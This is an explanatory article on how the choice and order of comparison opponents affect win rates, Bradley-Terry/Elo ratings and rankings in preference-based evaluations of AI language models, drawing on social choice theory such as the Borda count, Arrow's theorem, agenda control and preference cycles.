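# How the choice of comparison baselines decides who wins preference-based AI evaluations

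## What does it mean to say that one AI model beats another?

Preference-based evaluation compares AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A judge, who may be a person or another AI model, reads two models' answers to the same prompt and says which is better. Researchers and companies collect hundreds or thousands of these verdicts and turn them into a score or a ranking. The method suits tasks without an answer key, such as drafting a letter or explaining a tax rule, and its results appear in research papers, on public leaderboards and in product announcements. Because each verdict compares two answers, a model's score depends partly on which other models the evaluators chose to compare it with.

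### From a prompt to a score

Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, shows the procedure in its simplest form. It has collected human votes since April 2023. A visitor types any prompt, two models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for one of the answers without knowing which models wrote them. A visitor who cannot decide may press "tie" or "both are bad", or keep chatting until a winner emerges (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). The site reveals the models' names after the vote. Only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

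Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so many evaluations use an AI judge instead. The judge model receives the prompt and both answers, and is told to name the better one or declare a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared the verdicts of GPT-4, then the strongest such judge, with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students. Leaving ties aside, GPT-4 agreed with a human 85% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%. Agreement rose from about 70% for models of similar quality to close to 100% when one model was far better. The study's AI judges are now three years old, but the pattern still matters when choosing an opponent, because verdicts against a weak model are clear enough that any judge would repeat them, but become noisy when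 the two models are close in quality.

The simplest score is the win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins against a stated opponent or group of opponents. A tie usually counts as half a win, so a model that wins 60 comparisons, ties 10 and loses 30 has a win rate of 65%.

Chiang and colleagues asked judges to compare two answers rather than grade each one out of ten because thousands of strangers will not apply the same grading standard, but each of them can say which answer they prefer. Zheng and colleagues add that separate grades can miss small differences between two models, and that grades are likely to shift more than comparisons do when someone replaces the judge. The case for comparisons is not overwhelming, because in Zheng and colleagues' own tests GPT-4 matched human preferences about as well when it graded answers one at a time, though it gave more ties.

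Comparison also loses information. A win does not show that the winning answer was good, and if a tie counts as half a win for each side, a tie between two excellent answers is scored the same as a tie between two useless ones. A narrow preference usually counts as much as a strong one. A win rate, unlike a grade, has no meaning unless the opponent is specified. For example, Zheng and colleagues averaged each model's win rate over all its opponents on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. GPT-4 scored 66.1% in mathematics and 56.3% in coding, while the older GPT-3.5 scored 63.8% and 55.0%. GPT-4 was significantly better in direct comparison, but both models had failed some of the hard questions, and averaging over all opponents made them look nearly equal.

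### Who picks the opponent

Some benchmarks compare every model with one fixed opponent, called the baseline (or, in some papers, the anchor). AlpacaEval gives the tested model and the baseline the same 805 instructions. For each instruction, an AI judge estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so the baseline compared with itself scores exactly 50% (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*).

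Arena-Hard works similarly, using 500 difficult prompts that Li, Chiang and colleagues selected from 200,000 submitted to Chatbot Arena (*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, 2024). Its AI judge rates each pair of answers on a five-point scale, which preserves some of the difference between narrow and large wins, and the benchmark reports win rates against one strong baseline. It costs about $20 per model, which is cheap enough to run during development. The maintainers of a benchmark like this choose the baseline for everyone who uses it, and that baseline stays in place until they replace it.

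Chatbot Arena compares its models with one another instead of with a baseline, and combines the votes from all these pairings into a single ranking. Its text ranking of 22 November 2026 listed 427 models and 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). The pool of opponents takes the place of the baseline, and the site's rules on entry, matching and retirement determine which models are in it. Some tests mix the two designs. For example, *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a test of translation between Japanese and English, compares each new model with the same 20 anchor models.

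In a paper or a product launch, the developer chooses which model to compare its own against. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6, it reported that users in early testing of its programming tool had preferred the new model to its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5, roughly 70% of the time. That result is useful to a customer considering an upgrade, but of very little use in choosing between Anthropic and a competitor, because the comparison included no competitor's model.

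### Position and length

Judges also react to things other than quality, which complicates any comparison with a baseline. One example is position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. To measure it, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which gave pairs of nearly equal answers, and showed every pair to the judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases, and an early Claude model did so in only 24%. Because the answers were so similar, these figures overstate the problem for ordinary pairs. The usual remedy is to ask twice with the order swapped and count contradictory verdicts as a tie. *Who can we trust?* (2026) still finds systematic position bias in newer judges and corrects for it before computing scores.

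Length bias, a preference for longer answers, is harder to remove. Dubois and colleagues instructed AlpacaEval's baseline model to answer either as concisely as possible or in as much detail as possible. The concise answers had a win rate of 22.9% against the model's ordinary answers, and the detailed answers 64.3%. The researchers' correction for length estimates the win rate if both answers were equally long, and it narrows the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%.

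In this correction, the judge is swayed by the difference in length between the model's answer and the baseline's. A wordy model should therefore gain more against a terse baseline than against a wordy one. Length may also sway human voters. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of votes on the French platform Compar:IA, includes formatting and length in its statistical model and cautions against reading even the adjusted scores as measures of skill alone.

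### From win rates to ratings

Win rates are easy to compare as long as every model faces the same opponent. In a pool they can mislead, because a win over a weak model counts as much as a win over a strong one. Most leaderboards therefore use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each competitor a single strength score. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

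If two models have equal strengths, the formula gives each a 50% chance of winning. Only the difference between their strengths matters, so adding the same number to every model's strength changes no prediction. A computer estimates the strengths by searching for the set that makes the recorded verdicts, taken together, most probable. The formula does not account for ties, and *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) follows the common practice of recording each tie as half a win for each side.

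Leaderboards usually publish the strengths on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) gives the conversion as

Elo = 1500 + (400 / ln 10) × strength

The 1500 is arbitrary. The factor 400 / ln 10, about 174, makes a 400-point lead correspond to ten-to-one odds of winning. Arena calls its own rescaling "purely cosmetic" because it doesn't change the predictions.

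Suppose a model wins 75% of its comparisons with a baseline. Its odds of winning are 75 to 25, or 3 to 1. The base-10 logarithm of 3 is 0.477, and 400 times 0.477 is 191, so the model is about 191 Elo points above the baseline. The same arithmetic gives the other rows below.

| Elo lead | Odds of winning | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 7 | 1.04 to 1 | 51% |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
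| 191 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

A 75% win rate puts a model 191 rating points above the opponent it faced, but it doesn't show how the model would do against a third one. Against that model, it might win 90% of the time or lose more often than it wins. A higher win rate also doesn't always mean a higher rating. A model that wins 75% of the time against an opponent rated 1,200 gets a rating of 1,391, while a model that wins half the time against an opponent rated 1,400 gets a rating of 1,400.

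The table includes a 7-point row because 7 points separated first place from second in Arena's November ranking, where Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,527 and Gemini 4 Argon 1,520. A lead of that size predicts 51 wins in 100 and is within the margin of error, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly report on the rankings. The tenth model was 26 points behind the first, which still predicts fewer than 54 wins in 100 for the leader. A small effect from the choice of opponents can therefore reorder the top models.

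People often call these ratings "Elo scores", although the original Elo system works differently. After every match, it moves points from the loser to the winner, and it moves more points when the result is more surprising. *MedArena* (2026), in which clinicians judge answers to medical questions, uses a maximum adjustment of 4 points, so a win over an equal opponent is worth 2. This suits chess players, whose skill changes over the years, but a given version of a language model does not improve between matches, so the order of the matches only adds noise. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, reshuffled the same 1,000 simulated results between two models and found that the ratings from any single order were unstable when the models were nearly equal. Chatbot Arena began with Elo updates and later switched to Bradley-Terry, which uses all the votes at once.

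### Matches that never took place

A pool of 427 models contains 90,951 possible pairs. Arena's nine million votes average about 100 per pair, but Chiang and colleagues describe a matching system that deliberately concentrates votes on some pairs. For pairs with few or no votes, the prediction of which model would win comes from the models' strength scores.

Suppose judges prefer model A to model B in 75% of comparisons and B to model C in 60%, but nobody has compared A with C. The odds are 3 to 1 and 1.5 to 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these multiply to give A odds of 4.5 to 1 against C, or an expected win rate of 82%. On the Elo scale, the same leads are 191 and 70 points, which add up to 261. A new model therefore needs matches against only a few others to be ranked relative to all the rest.

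The inference assumes that the probability that A beats B depends only on the two models, each of which has one score. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) states the assumption in this standard form. Boubdir and colleagues describe a looser version, transitivity, as the central assumption behind language model leaderboards: if A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C. Bradley-Terry also fixes how often A beats C, which here must be 82% of the time and not, say, 55%.

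This can fail in ordinary ways. A may beat B because its answers are longer, and C's answers may be longer still. Suppose judges compare A with C, and A wins only 55% of the time. No three strength scores can reproduce 75%, 60% and 55% together, so the fitted scores are a compromise. If each pair has the same number of votes, the best fit predicts that A beats both B and C 65% of the time and that B and C are level, even though judges who compared B and C directly preferred B 60% of the time. If C had beaten A, the three results would have formed a cycle, and no ranking could have agreed with all of them.

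Chiang and colleagues do not claim that the assumption holds exactly, and their confidence intervals remain valid for the best-fitting scores even when it fails. But which scores fit best depends on how the matches are weighted, and they give every pair of models in the pool equal weight. When one number per model is not enough, the rating therefore summarises how a model did against that particular pool. More votes will narrow the interval around the rating whether or not the pool was sensible.

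## When can the choice or order of opponents change the winner?

Voting has the same problem. A candidate with no chance of winning may change who wins, and a committee that votes on its options two at a time may reach a different decision if it takes them in a different order. Researchers in social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, have analyzed such cases since the eighteenth century, and much of their work applies to AI evaluation. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) treats each task as a voter and each AI system as a candidate. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) does the same for benchmarks of language understanding.

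A preference-based evaluation can be treated as an election. A judge's ranking of all the models' answers to one prompt is a ballot, each prompt produces a separate ballot, and the scoring method is the voting rule. The main difference is that most judges don't rank all the models. A visitor to Chatbot Arena compares two, so the organisers learn only the share of votes each model wins against each opponent it meets. Many voting rules need only those shares.

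### When every baseline gives the same order

Under the Bradley-Terry model, p(A, B), the share of comparisons that A wins against B, depends only on the difference between their strengths. A stronger AI model therefore has a higher win rate than a weaker one against any opponent, so every baseline gives the same order. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah and Wainwright, 2015) points out that the same is true of any model in which the chance of winning rises with the difference between two scores.

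This guarantee covers the order but not the size of the gap. Suppose A is 50 Elo points above B. With B as the baseline, A scores 57.1% and B 50%. With a baseline 600 points below B, A scores 97.7% and B 96.9%. A still leads, but by about a tenth as much, so an evaluator would need many more prompts to detect the difference.

Shah and Wainwright also cite several studies in which Bradley-Terry and related models fit real comparisons poorly. Even when these models are wrong, the ranking can stay the same whichever opponents are chosen. The condition for this is strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if A beats B at least half the time, A does at least as well as B against every third opponent. Leaving exact ties aside, the proof takes two steps.

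1. Suppose that all the models in the pool give the same order when they serve as baselines, and that A beats B more than half the time. With B as the baseline, B scores 50% against itself and A scores more, so A ranks higher. Because all the baselines agree, A also ranks higher with any third model C as the baseline. So p(A, C) is greater than p(B, C) for every C, which is strong stochastic transitivity.
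2. Suppose instead that strong stochastic transitivity holds and that A beats B more than half the time. Then A does at least as well as B against every C, so A ranks higher whichever model is the baseline.

The first step relies on using B itself as a baseline. If an evaluator tries only baselines other than A and B, B may rank above A with every one of them, even though judges prefer A when they compare the two directly. Getting the same ranking from a handful of baselines is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

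Strong stochastic transitivity is a much stricter condition than the absence of cycles. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time. Statisticians distinguish three conditions on how often A must then beat C, described for example in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) and *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026).

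| Stochastic transitivity | A must beat C at least |
|---|---|
| Weak | half the time |
| Moderate | as often as the smaller of p(A, B) and p(B, C) |
| Strong | as often as the larger of p(A, B) and p(B, C) |

The weak condition rules out only cycles. The strong condition in the table is equivalent to the one about third opponents, although they look different. Aldous and Kolesnik (2018) proved this in an appendix to *To stay discovered* because they could not find a published proof.

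Suppose again that A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and A beats C only 55% of the time. There is no cycle, and A beats both other models. But these results violate the strong condition, which requires A to beat C at least 75% of the time. With C as the baseline, B scores 60% and A scores 55%, so B ranks above A even though A beats B 75% of the time.

*Models for Paired Comparison Data* describes how cycles can arise when options have several aspects and different aspects decide different comparisons. This can also break the strong condition without producing a cycle, for instance if accuracy decides between A and B but length often decides between A and C.

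The strong condition also matters for predicting results between pairs that never meet. According to *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), statisticians can meaningfully estimate win probabilities from incomplete data under strong stochastic transitivity, but not under the moderate or weak conditions. Knowing only that a pool contains no cycles therefore does little to help predict how A would do against an opponent it has not met.

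### An example with no cycle

Suppose a judge ranks the answers of four models, A, B, X and Y, on 100 prompts. The judge gives only two different rankings.

| Number of prompts | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | A | Y | B | X |
| 45 | B | X | A | Y |

The 55 prompts might be programming tasks and the other 45 letters. One model's win rate against another is the share of prompts on which it ranks higher. The table shows the win rate of the model in each row against the model in each column, and its average over the three opponents.

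| | A | B | X | Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 100% | 70% |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 45% | 63.3% |
| Y | 0% | 55% | 55% | – | 36.7% |
| X | 45% | 0% | – | 45% | 30% |

A beats each of the other three models in head-to-head majority comparisons, which makes it the Condorcet winner. Among those three, Y beats both B and X, and B beats X, so the majority order is A, Y, B, X, with no cycle.

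The choice of baseline nevertheless decides which of A and B ranks higher. B ranks higher with X as the baseline, scoring 100% to A's 55%, and A ranks higher with Y, scoring 100% to B's 45%. Both results are accurate, and more prompts of the same kind would not bring them closer together. The moderate condition holds for every set of three models here, so even a fairly demanding form of transitivity does not stop the baseline from changing the ranking. Only the strong condition fails, because B beats X every time and A beats B, yet A beats X just 55% of the time.

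Averaging over the pool seems fairer than relying on one baseline, and in this pool it puts A first. If someone then adds an exact copy of X, A and B themselves do not change, and the judge still ranks every pair of the original models as before.

- A's average becomes (55 + 100 + 55 + 55) / 4 = 66.25%.
- B's average becomes (45 + 45 + 100 + 100) / 4 = 72.5%.

B now leads, although A still beats B, X, Y and the new copy. If the added opponent had been a copy of Y instead, A would have risen to 77.5% and B would have fallen to 58.75%.

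The reversal still occurs with a Bradley-Terry fit. If every pair has the same number of votes, A is about 40 Elo points ahead of B in the original pool and about 42 points behind B after the copy of X is added.

The example is deliberately extreme, since real models rarely win every comparison, and its pool is tiny. A new opponent changes the gap between A's and B's average win rates by roughly the difference between their win rates against it, divided by the number of opponents. In a pool of 427 models, adding one against which B did 45 percentage points better than A would move the gap by only about 0.1 points. That could change their order only if they were almost level. A family of ten similar models would move the gap by about one point, roughly as much as a 7-point Elo lead adds to a model's chance of winning a direct comparison.

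### The Borda count

The average win rate is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. In a paper published in 1781, the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed that each voter rank all the candidates and that each candidate receive points according to its place. In the usual version, a candidate earns one point for every candidate ranked below it, so with four candidates, first place earns three points, second place two, third place one and last place none. A candidate's Borda count is the sum of its points over all ballots.

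In the original pool, A comes first on 55 prompts and third on 45, so it gets 55 × 3 + 45 × 1 = 210 points. B comes third on 55 and first on 45, so it gets 55 × 1 + 45 × 3 = 190. Dividing by 100 prompts and three opponents gives 70% for A and 63.3% for B, the same averages as before.

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model usually produces the same ranking as this kind of point counting, though the two methods look very different. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved this in a study of how developers train chatbots on human preferences. In that setting, the options are answers rather than models, and the fitted scores become the target for training, but the same mathematics applies to a leaderboard.

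The reason lies in a property of the best fit: each model's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. If s(A) is A's fitted score, and every pair has equal weight, then

Σ 1 / (1 + e^(s(C) − s(A))) = Σ p(A, C)

where both sums run over every model C in the pool, including A itself, which counts as half a win on each side. The right-hand side is A's average win rate multiplied by the size of the pool, and so ranks the models in Borda order. The left-hand side rises as s(A) rises, and its formula is the same for every model, because they all face the same list of opponents. A model with a larger total on the right must therefore have a higher score on the left.

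Siththaranjan and colleagues' theorem assumes unlimited data, with every pair of options equally likely to be compared. It also requires each option to be free to take any score, which is true of a leaderboard but not quite true of a neural network that scores answers. Finally, the fit must either include a small penalty on extreme scores or have a finite best solution. Without a penalty, there is no finite best solution if one model wins every comparison, because raising its score always improves the fit.

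The equation also holds for win rates observed in limited data if every pair has votes and carries equal weight. Unequal weights can change the ranking. In the four-model example, if every vote counts equally, doubling the votes in every match that involves X gives A and B exactly the same scores as adding a copy of X, so B overtakes A without any new model entering. Chatbot Arena gives each pair equal weight, which guards against this effect but not against the addition of an actual copy.

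The link to Borda also depends on the fitting method. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) examines another common method, which scores competitors by the long-run behaviour of a random walk between them. This method gives the same ranking as Borda if the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, but otherwise the two can place a pair of competitors in opposite orders, even when the competitors' Borda counts differ by a clear margin. The paper adds that the Borda count becomes ambiguous when some pairs never meet, because there is no agreed win rate to use for those pairs.

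Borda uses information that a simple majority ignores. In the four-model example, B beats X on every prompt while A loses to X on 45 of them, which would matter to someone who expected to use the models mainly on tasks where X was the realistic alternative. Borda also has a useful property called population consistency, which means that if A wins on two separate sets of prompts, A also wins when an evaluator combines them. Lanctot and colleagues report that no deterministic rule can have this property and also elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, so evaluators must choose which matters more to them.

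The Borda count, which ranks options by average win rate, can choose an option that has a lower average value than another and loses to it by majority vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three options. Option a is worth 10 to 60% of judges and 0 to the rest, option b is worth 3 to 90% of judges and 1 to the rest, and option c is worth 2 to everyone. The average values are 6 for a, 2.8 for b and 2 for c, and a beats each of the others with 60% of the vote. But b beats c with 90%, so b wins the Borda count with an average win rate of 65%, compared with 60% for a. Without c, a would have won.

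### Irrelevant alternatives and Arrow's theorem

These examples violate a principle that voting theorists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It requires that the ranking of A relative to B not depend on whether a third option is present. The third option is "irrelevant" in the sense that it should have no bearing on the choice between A and B, however good it is.

Rofin and colleagues used two older benchmarks to measure how often adding a system changes the order of the existing ones under different voting rules. In each of 50 runs, they started with two randomly chosen systems, added others one at a time, and counted the changes. On GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding datasets with 30 competing systems, the order changed about 8.0 times per run under Borda. It changed about 2.8 times under the Copeland rule, which compares the number of rivals a system beats with the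 number that beat it. On SuperGLUE, a harder successor with 22 systems, the order changed 5.4 times under Borda and 0.9 times under Copeland. The order never changed under ordinary average scores, because a system's score on a dataset doesn't depend on the other systems. Averaging can't solve the problem when judges only compare answers, because those comparisons don't give a system a score independent of its opponents.

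Could a cleverer voting rule solve the problem completely? The economist Kenneth Arrow showed around 1950 that it could not. Arrow's theorem concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. In its usual form, it states that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a complete ranking, without cycles, for every possible set of ballots.
- If every voter prefers A to B, the group ranking places A above B.
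- The group's order of A and B depends only on how each voter orders A and B.
- No single voter decides the whole ranking regardless of everyone else.

The third condition is Arrow's version of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Majority voting on each pair meets it but can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. Borda always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, but breaks the third condition. An evaluation with one judge and one prompt would meet the first three conditions by breaking the fourth.

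If a benchmark compares A and B with a fixed baseline X, adding Y changes neither score, so new models cannot change the order of A and B. This is an advantage over a pool. However, the order depends only on how judges compare each model with X, not on how they compare A with B. The design therefore still breaks Arrow's third condition, but the only outside model that affects the order is X, which the benchmark's maintainers choose.

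The theorem concerns what a rule can guarantee for every possible set of ballots, so it does not show that any particular leaderboard is wrong. The problem may not arise with actual ballots. If judges' preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, then majority comparisons, average win rates and every fixed baseline rank the models in the same order, and there is no trade-off. Data on judges' preferences are needed to check whether this condition holds.

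Copies deserve separate treatment because they are easy to make. In 1987 the economist Nicolaus Tideman defined a group of candidates as clones if no voter ranks any outsider between them, though voters may disagree about which clone is best. X and its copy meet this definition. Two versions of a language model with slightly different training would often only nearly meet it, so in AI evaluation a clone usually means any identical or nearly identical entry. Lanctot and colleagues call a voting rule clone-consistent if adding near duplicates leaves the ranking unchanged. In their comparison of nine rules, Borda and Copeland both fail this test, even though Copeland always elects a Condorcet winner when one exists.

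Adding clones, or copies of an agent, can distort ratings without changing the ranking. Lanctot and colleagues consider three agents in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. With one copy of each, a Bradley-Terry fit gives A about a 78% chance against C, already below the actual 90%. With ten copies of B, the prediction falls to 63% because the many close matches against B outweigh the lopsided result between A and C. Experiments on real Arena votes, such as those in *Leaderboard Hacking*, show that added copies can also change models' ranks.

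### The order in which options meet

In the comparisons so far, every option has faced either every other option or the same baseline. Committees often instead vote on two options, drop the loser, put the winner against a third option, and continue until one is left. The order of the options is called the agenda. If preferences contain a cycle, whoever sets the agenda can choose the result.

Suppose a third of judges rank three models A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with two thirds of the vote. If two models are compared first and the winner faces the third, the third model always wins, so the order of comparisons decides the winner.

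| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| C against A | C | C against B | B |

Each model wins under one agenda, the one in which it enters last. All voters vote honestly, and no vote is close.

A Condorcet winner wins a knockout vote in any order, because it beats the current leader when it enters and then beats every later challenger. This assumes sincere voting, meaning that each voter chooses the option they prefer in the current pair instead of voting tactically with later rounds in mind. In the example with A, B, X and Y, every agenda ends with A, with or without extra copies of X, even though the average win rate does not give a stable answer.

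*Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) is the best-known study of how much power an agenda-setter has when there is no Condorcet winner. It treats options as points in a space of two or more dimensions, such as spending on schools and spending on roads. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers whichever option is closer to it. An unbeatable point almost never exists. When there isn't one, a chain of majority votes leads from any point to any other, including points far from what anyone wants, so an agenda-setter who knew the voters' preferences could take the group almost anywhere. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the result to a much wider range of preferences.

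Later work made this look less alarming. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) lists what the agenda-setter needs: full knowledge of everyone's preferences, voters who notice tiny differences and vote sincerely, and freedom to hold as many votes as necessary on any options in any order. It also shows that moving a group away from the centre of opinion can take an impractically long agenda. The difficulty depends on the size of a region called the yolk. In two dimensions, this is the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side. When the yolk is small, opinion has a fairly clear centre, and moving the group far from it takes many votes.

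Tactical voting also limits the agenda-setter, at least in theory. According to *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, earlier research found that agenda-setters have near-dictatorial power over sincere voters but much less over tactical ones. That research considered only agendas in which the winner of each vote meets the next option. Real legislatures also use other kinds of agenda, and allowing for these increases the agenda-setter's influence even over tactical voters.

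Plott and Levine (1978) tested agenda power on real people. Both researchers belonged to a large flying club that was about to choose a new fleet of aircraft by majority vote at a single meeting. Members disagreed strongly about the few hundred fleets still under consideration, and Plott and Levine, who had their own preferences, had an opportunity to shape the agenda. They then studied agenda influence in experiments, and the results indicated that the club's decision was not an accident. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* concludes that controlling the agenda alone can control a group's decision in some circumstances, but Plott and Levine had not yet found the limits of those circumstances. Their agendas involved votes between sets of options, and their theory allows for people who follow different decision rules, so the study is evidence that agendas can matter in practice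 but does not directly test McKelvey's theorem.

### Champions and challengers

Companies often choose AI models the way a committee votes through an agenda, two options at a time. A company keeps one model in service, the champion, and tests each new candidate against it. If judges prefer the candidate, it becomes the new champion, and the company stops testing the old one. A developer that compares each release only with its predecessor produces a similar chain of results.

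With the three-way cycle above, this procedure can bring a company back to its first model after three apparent improvements. A company that starts with A finds that judges prefer C by two to one, and switches. It later finds that they prefer B to C by two to one, and switches again. If it then tested A against B, A would win by the same margin, and the company would switch back to A. The company couldn't detect the cycle from any single test, because each compares only two models, but it could do so by also testing its current model against some of those it replaced earlier.

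McKelvey's theorem applies only partly to AI evaluations. It concerns a continuous space containing every possible option, whereas a company chooses from a short list of models that may contain no cycle. Judges also miss small differences, so long chains of narrow wins are less reliable. However, it is very reasonable to assume that judges vote sincerely when they see two anonymous answers and know nothing about later rounds. An evaluator who has already run the comparisons in private also knows the judges' preferences far better than most committee chairs know their voters' preferences.

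Even without a cycle, the order of testing matters when each test is small. Suppose one model beats each of ten rivals on 55% of prompts, and each test uses 100 new prompts. The better model will win on fewer than 50 prompts, and so lose the test, about 13% of the time. If it starts as champion and keeps its place after a tie, it has only about a 24% chance of remaining champion through all ten tests. If it enters last, it needs to win only one test outright, and its chance is about 82%. Using more prompts per test shrinks this difference toward zero but does not remove the effect of a cycle.

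### Why the order of votes changes Elo ratings

Sequential Elo ratings depend on order for yet another reason. After each match, the system changes model A's rating according to the rule

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The expected result is the chance of winning predicted from the current ratings, and K sets how much one match can change a rating.

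Suppose A and B both start at 1,400, K is 32, and each wins one of two matches. If A wins first, it rises to 1,416. Because A is now the favourite, losing the second match lowers its rating by about 17.5 points, to 1,398.5. If A loses first and then wins, it finishes at 1,401.5. A's record is the same in both cases, but the later result counts slightly more.

The instability that Boubdir and colleagues found between nearly equal models increased with K. It faded when one model won at least 60% of the time, or when they averaged the ratings over at least 100 random orders.

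Averaging over match orders did not correct every mistake. In one simulation, A beat B 51% of the time and B beat a third model, C, 75% of the time. With the Elo parameter K set to 1, B finished above A both after a single order and after averaging 100 orders. With K set to 16, a single order still put B first, by about 41 points, but the average of 100 orders put A first by about 7. The choice of K therefore decided which of the two nearly equal models ranked first after averaging. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) also lists inconsistent rankings among the problems of using Elo to compare language models.

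Bradley-Terry fitting removes this order effect because, as *Leaderboard Hacking* notes, it gives every vote the same weight regardless of when it was cast. Adding another copy of X can still change the winner.

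## Do judges prefer AI answers in circles?

A cycle, in which judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, can arise in three ways. A single judge may choose inconsistently, several consistent judges may disagree, or there may be too few votes to reveal the true order. Collecting more votes removes only the third kind of cycle.

### One person's choices

The best-known example is from the psychologist Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He asked students to choose between pairs drawn from five gambles. The first offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each gamble after that offered a slightly better chance of winning a prize 25 cents smaller, and the last offered an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. The students saw the chances as shaded sectors of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win, and students tended to choose the larger prize. When they compared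 the first gamble with the last, the difference in chances was obvious, and they tended to choose the better chance. An AI judge could behave similarly if it favoured better formatting when two answers differed slightly in accuracy, but favoured the more accurate answer when the difference was large.

Tversky selected eight of 18 students for the main experiment because a preliminary test suggested they would choose in cycles. His results therefore show that such cycles can occur, but not how common they are.

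Michel Regenwetter and colleagues later objected that many apparent violations of transitivity are sampling error. People do not always make the same choice when asked twice, so someone indifferent between A and B may still choose A 11 times out of 20. If a person chooses at random between three options, the majority choices on the three pairs form a cycle in two of the eight possible results, or a quarter of the time. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) raised this kind of objection in a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, a study of brain activity that used its own index to identify intransitive people. They reclassified the participants using established statistical models of transitive choice, one of which lets a person's ranking vary from moment to moment. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* cites Regenwetter's analyses as evidence that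 violations are relatively rare.

Some cycles seem to be real. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* describes experiments by Butler and Pogrebna on options designed so that each is more likely than not to beat the next, and the last is more likely than not to beat the first. They concluded that the cycles in people's choices reflected their actual preferences rather than mistakes.

In less contrived comparisons, people are mostly consistent. In *Ordering motivation and Likert scale ratings*, 252 participants compared their own motives two at a time, and 8% of the groups of three were intransitive. The rate was 2.6% when the same people compared ages, heights and weights, which have a correct order. Carelessness could therefore account for some of the 8%.

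### Consistent people who disagree

A group can have cyclic preferences even if none of its members does. Suppose three people each rank three answers at random. Each person has six possible rankings, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible sets of rankings. For the majority to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, at least two people must agree with each preference, making at least six agreements in total. A consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences, so each person must agree with exactly two and reject a different one. This happens only when one person ranks the answers ABC, another BCA and another CAB, which can occur in six ways. The opposite cycle can also occur in six ways, so the probability of a cycle is 12/216, or 1 in 18.

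The same reasoning limits how large the majorities in a cycle can be. If every judge has a consistent ranking, the shares who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A cannot add up to more than 200%. The agenda example, with three two-thirds majorities, was at this limit. If the same judges compare all three pairs on the same prompts and each majority is 75%, the shares add up to 225%, so some judges must have chosen in circles themselves.

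Cycles become more likely as the number of answers grows. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that when at least three people rank answers at random, the probability of a cycle approaches 100% exponentially fast. For three people, this follows from dividing the answers into separate groups of three, each with a 1 in 18 chance of a cycle. Thirty answers make ten groups, so the chance of a cycle is at least 1 − (17/18)^10, or about 44%. With 300 answers, it is at least 99.7%.

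Cycles matter for training chatbots as well as ranking them, because developers often train chatbots to earn high scores from a reward model fitted to human preferences. Liu and colleagues show that, ties aside, such scores can agree with every majority preference if and only if there is no cycle. They also examine Nash learning from human feedback, which uses the probability that people prefer one answer to another instead of a score for each answer. Under this method, the ideal chatbot always gives the answer that beats all the others, if there is one. Otherwise, it varies its answers, which preserves some minority preferences.

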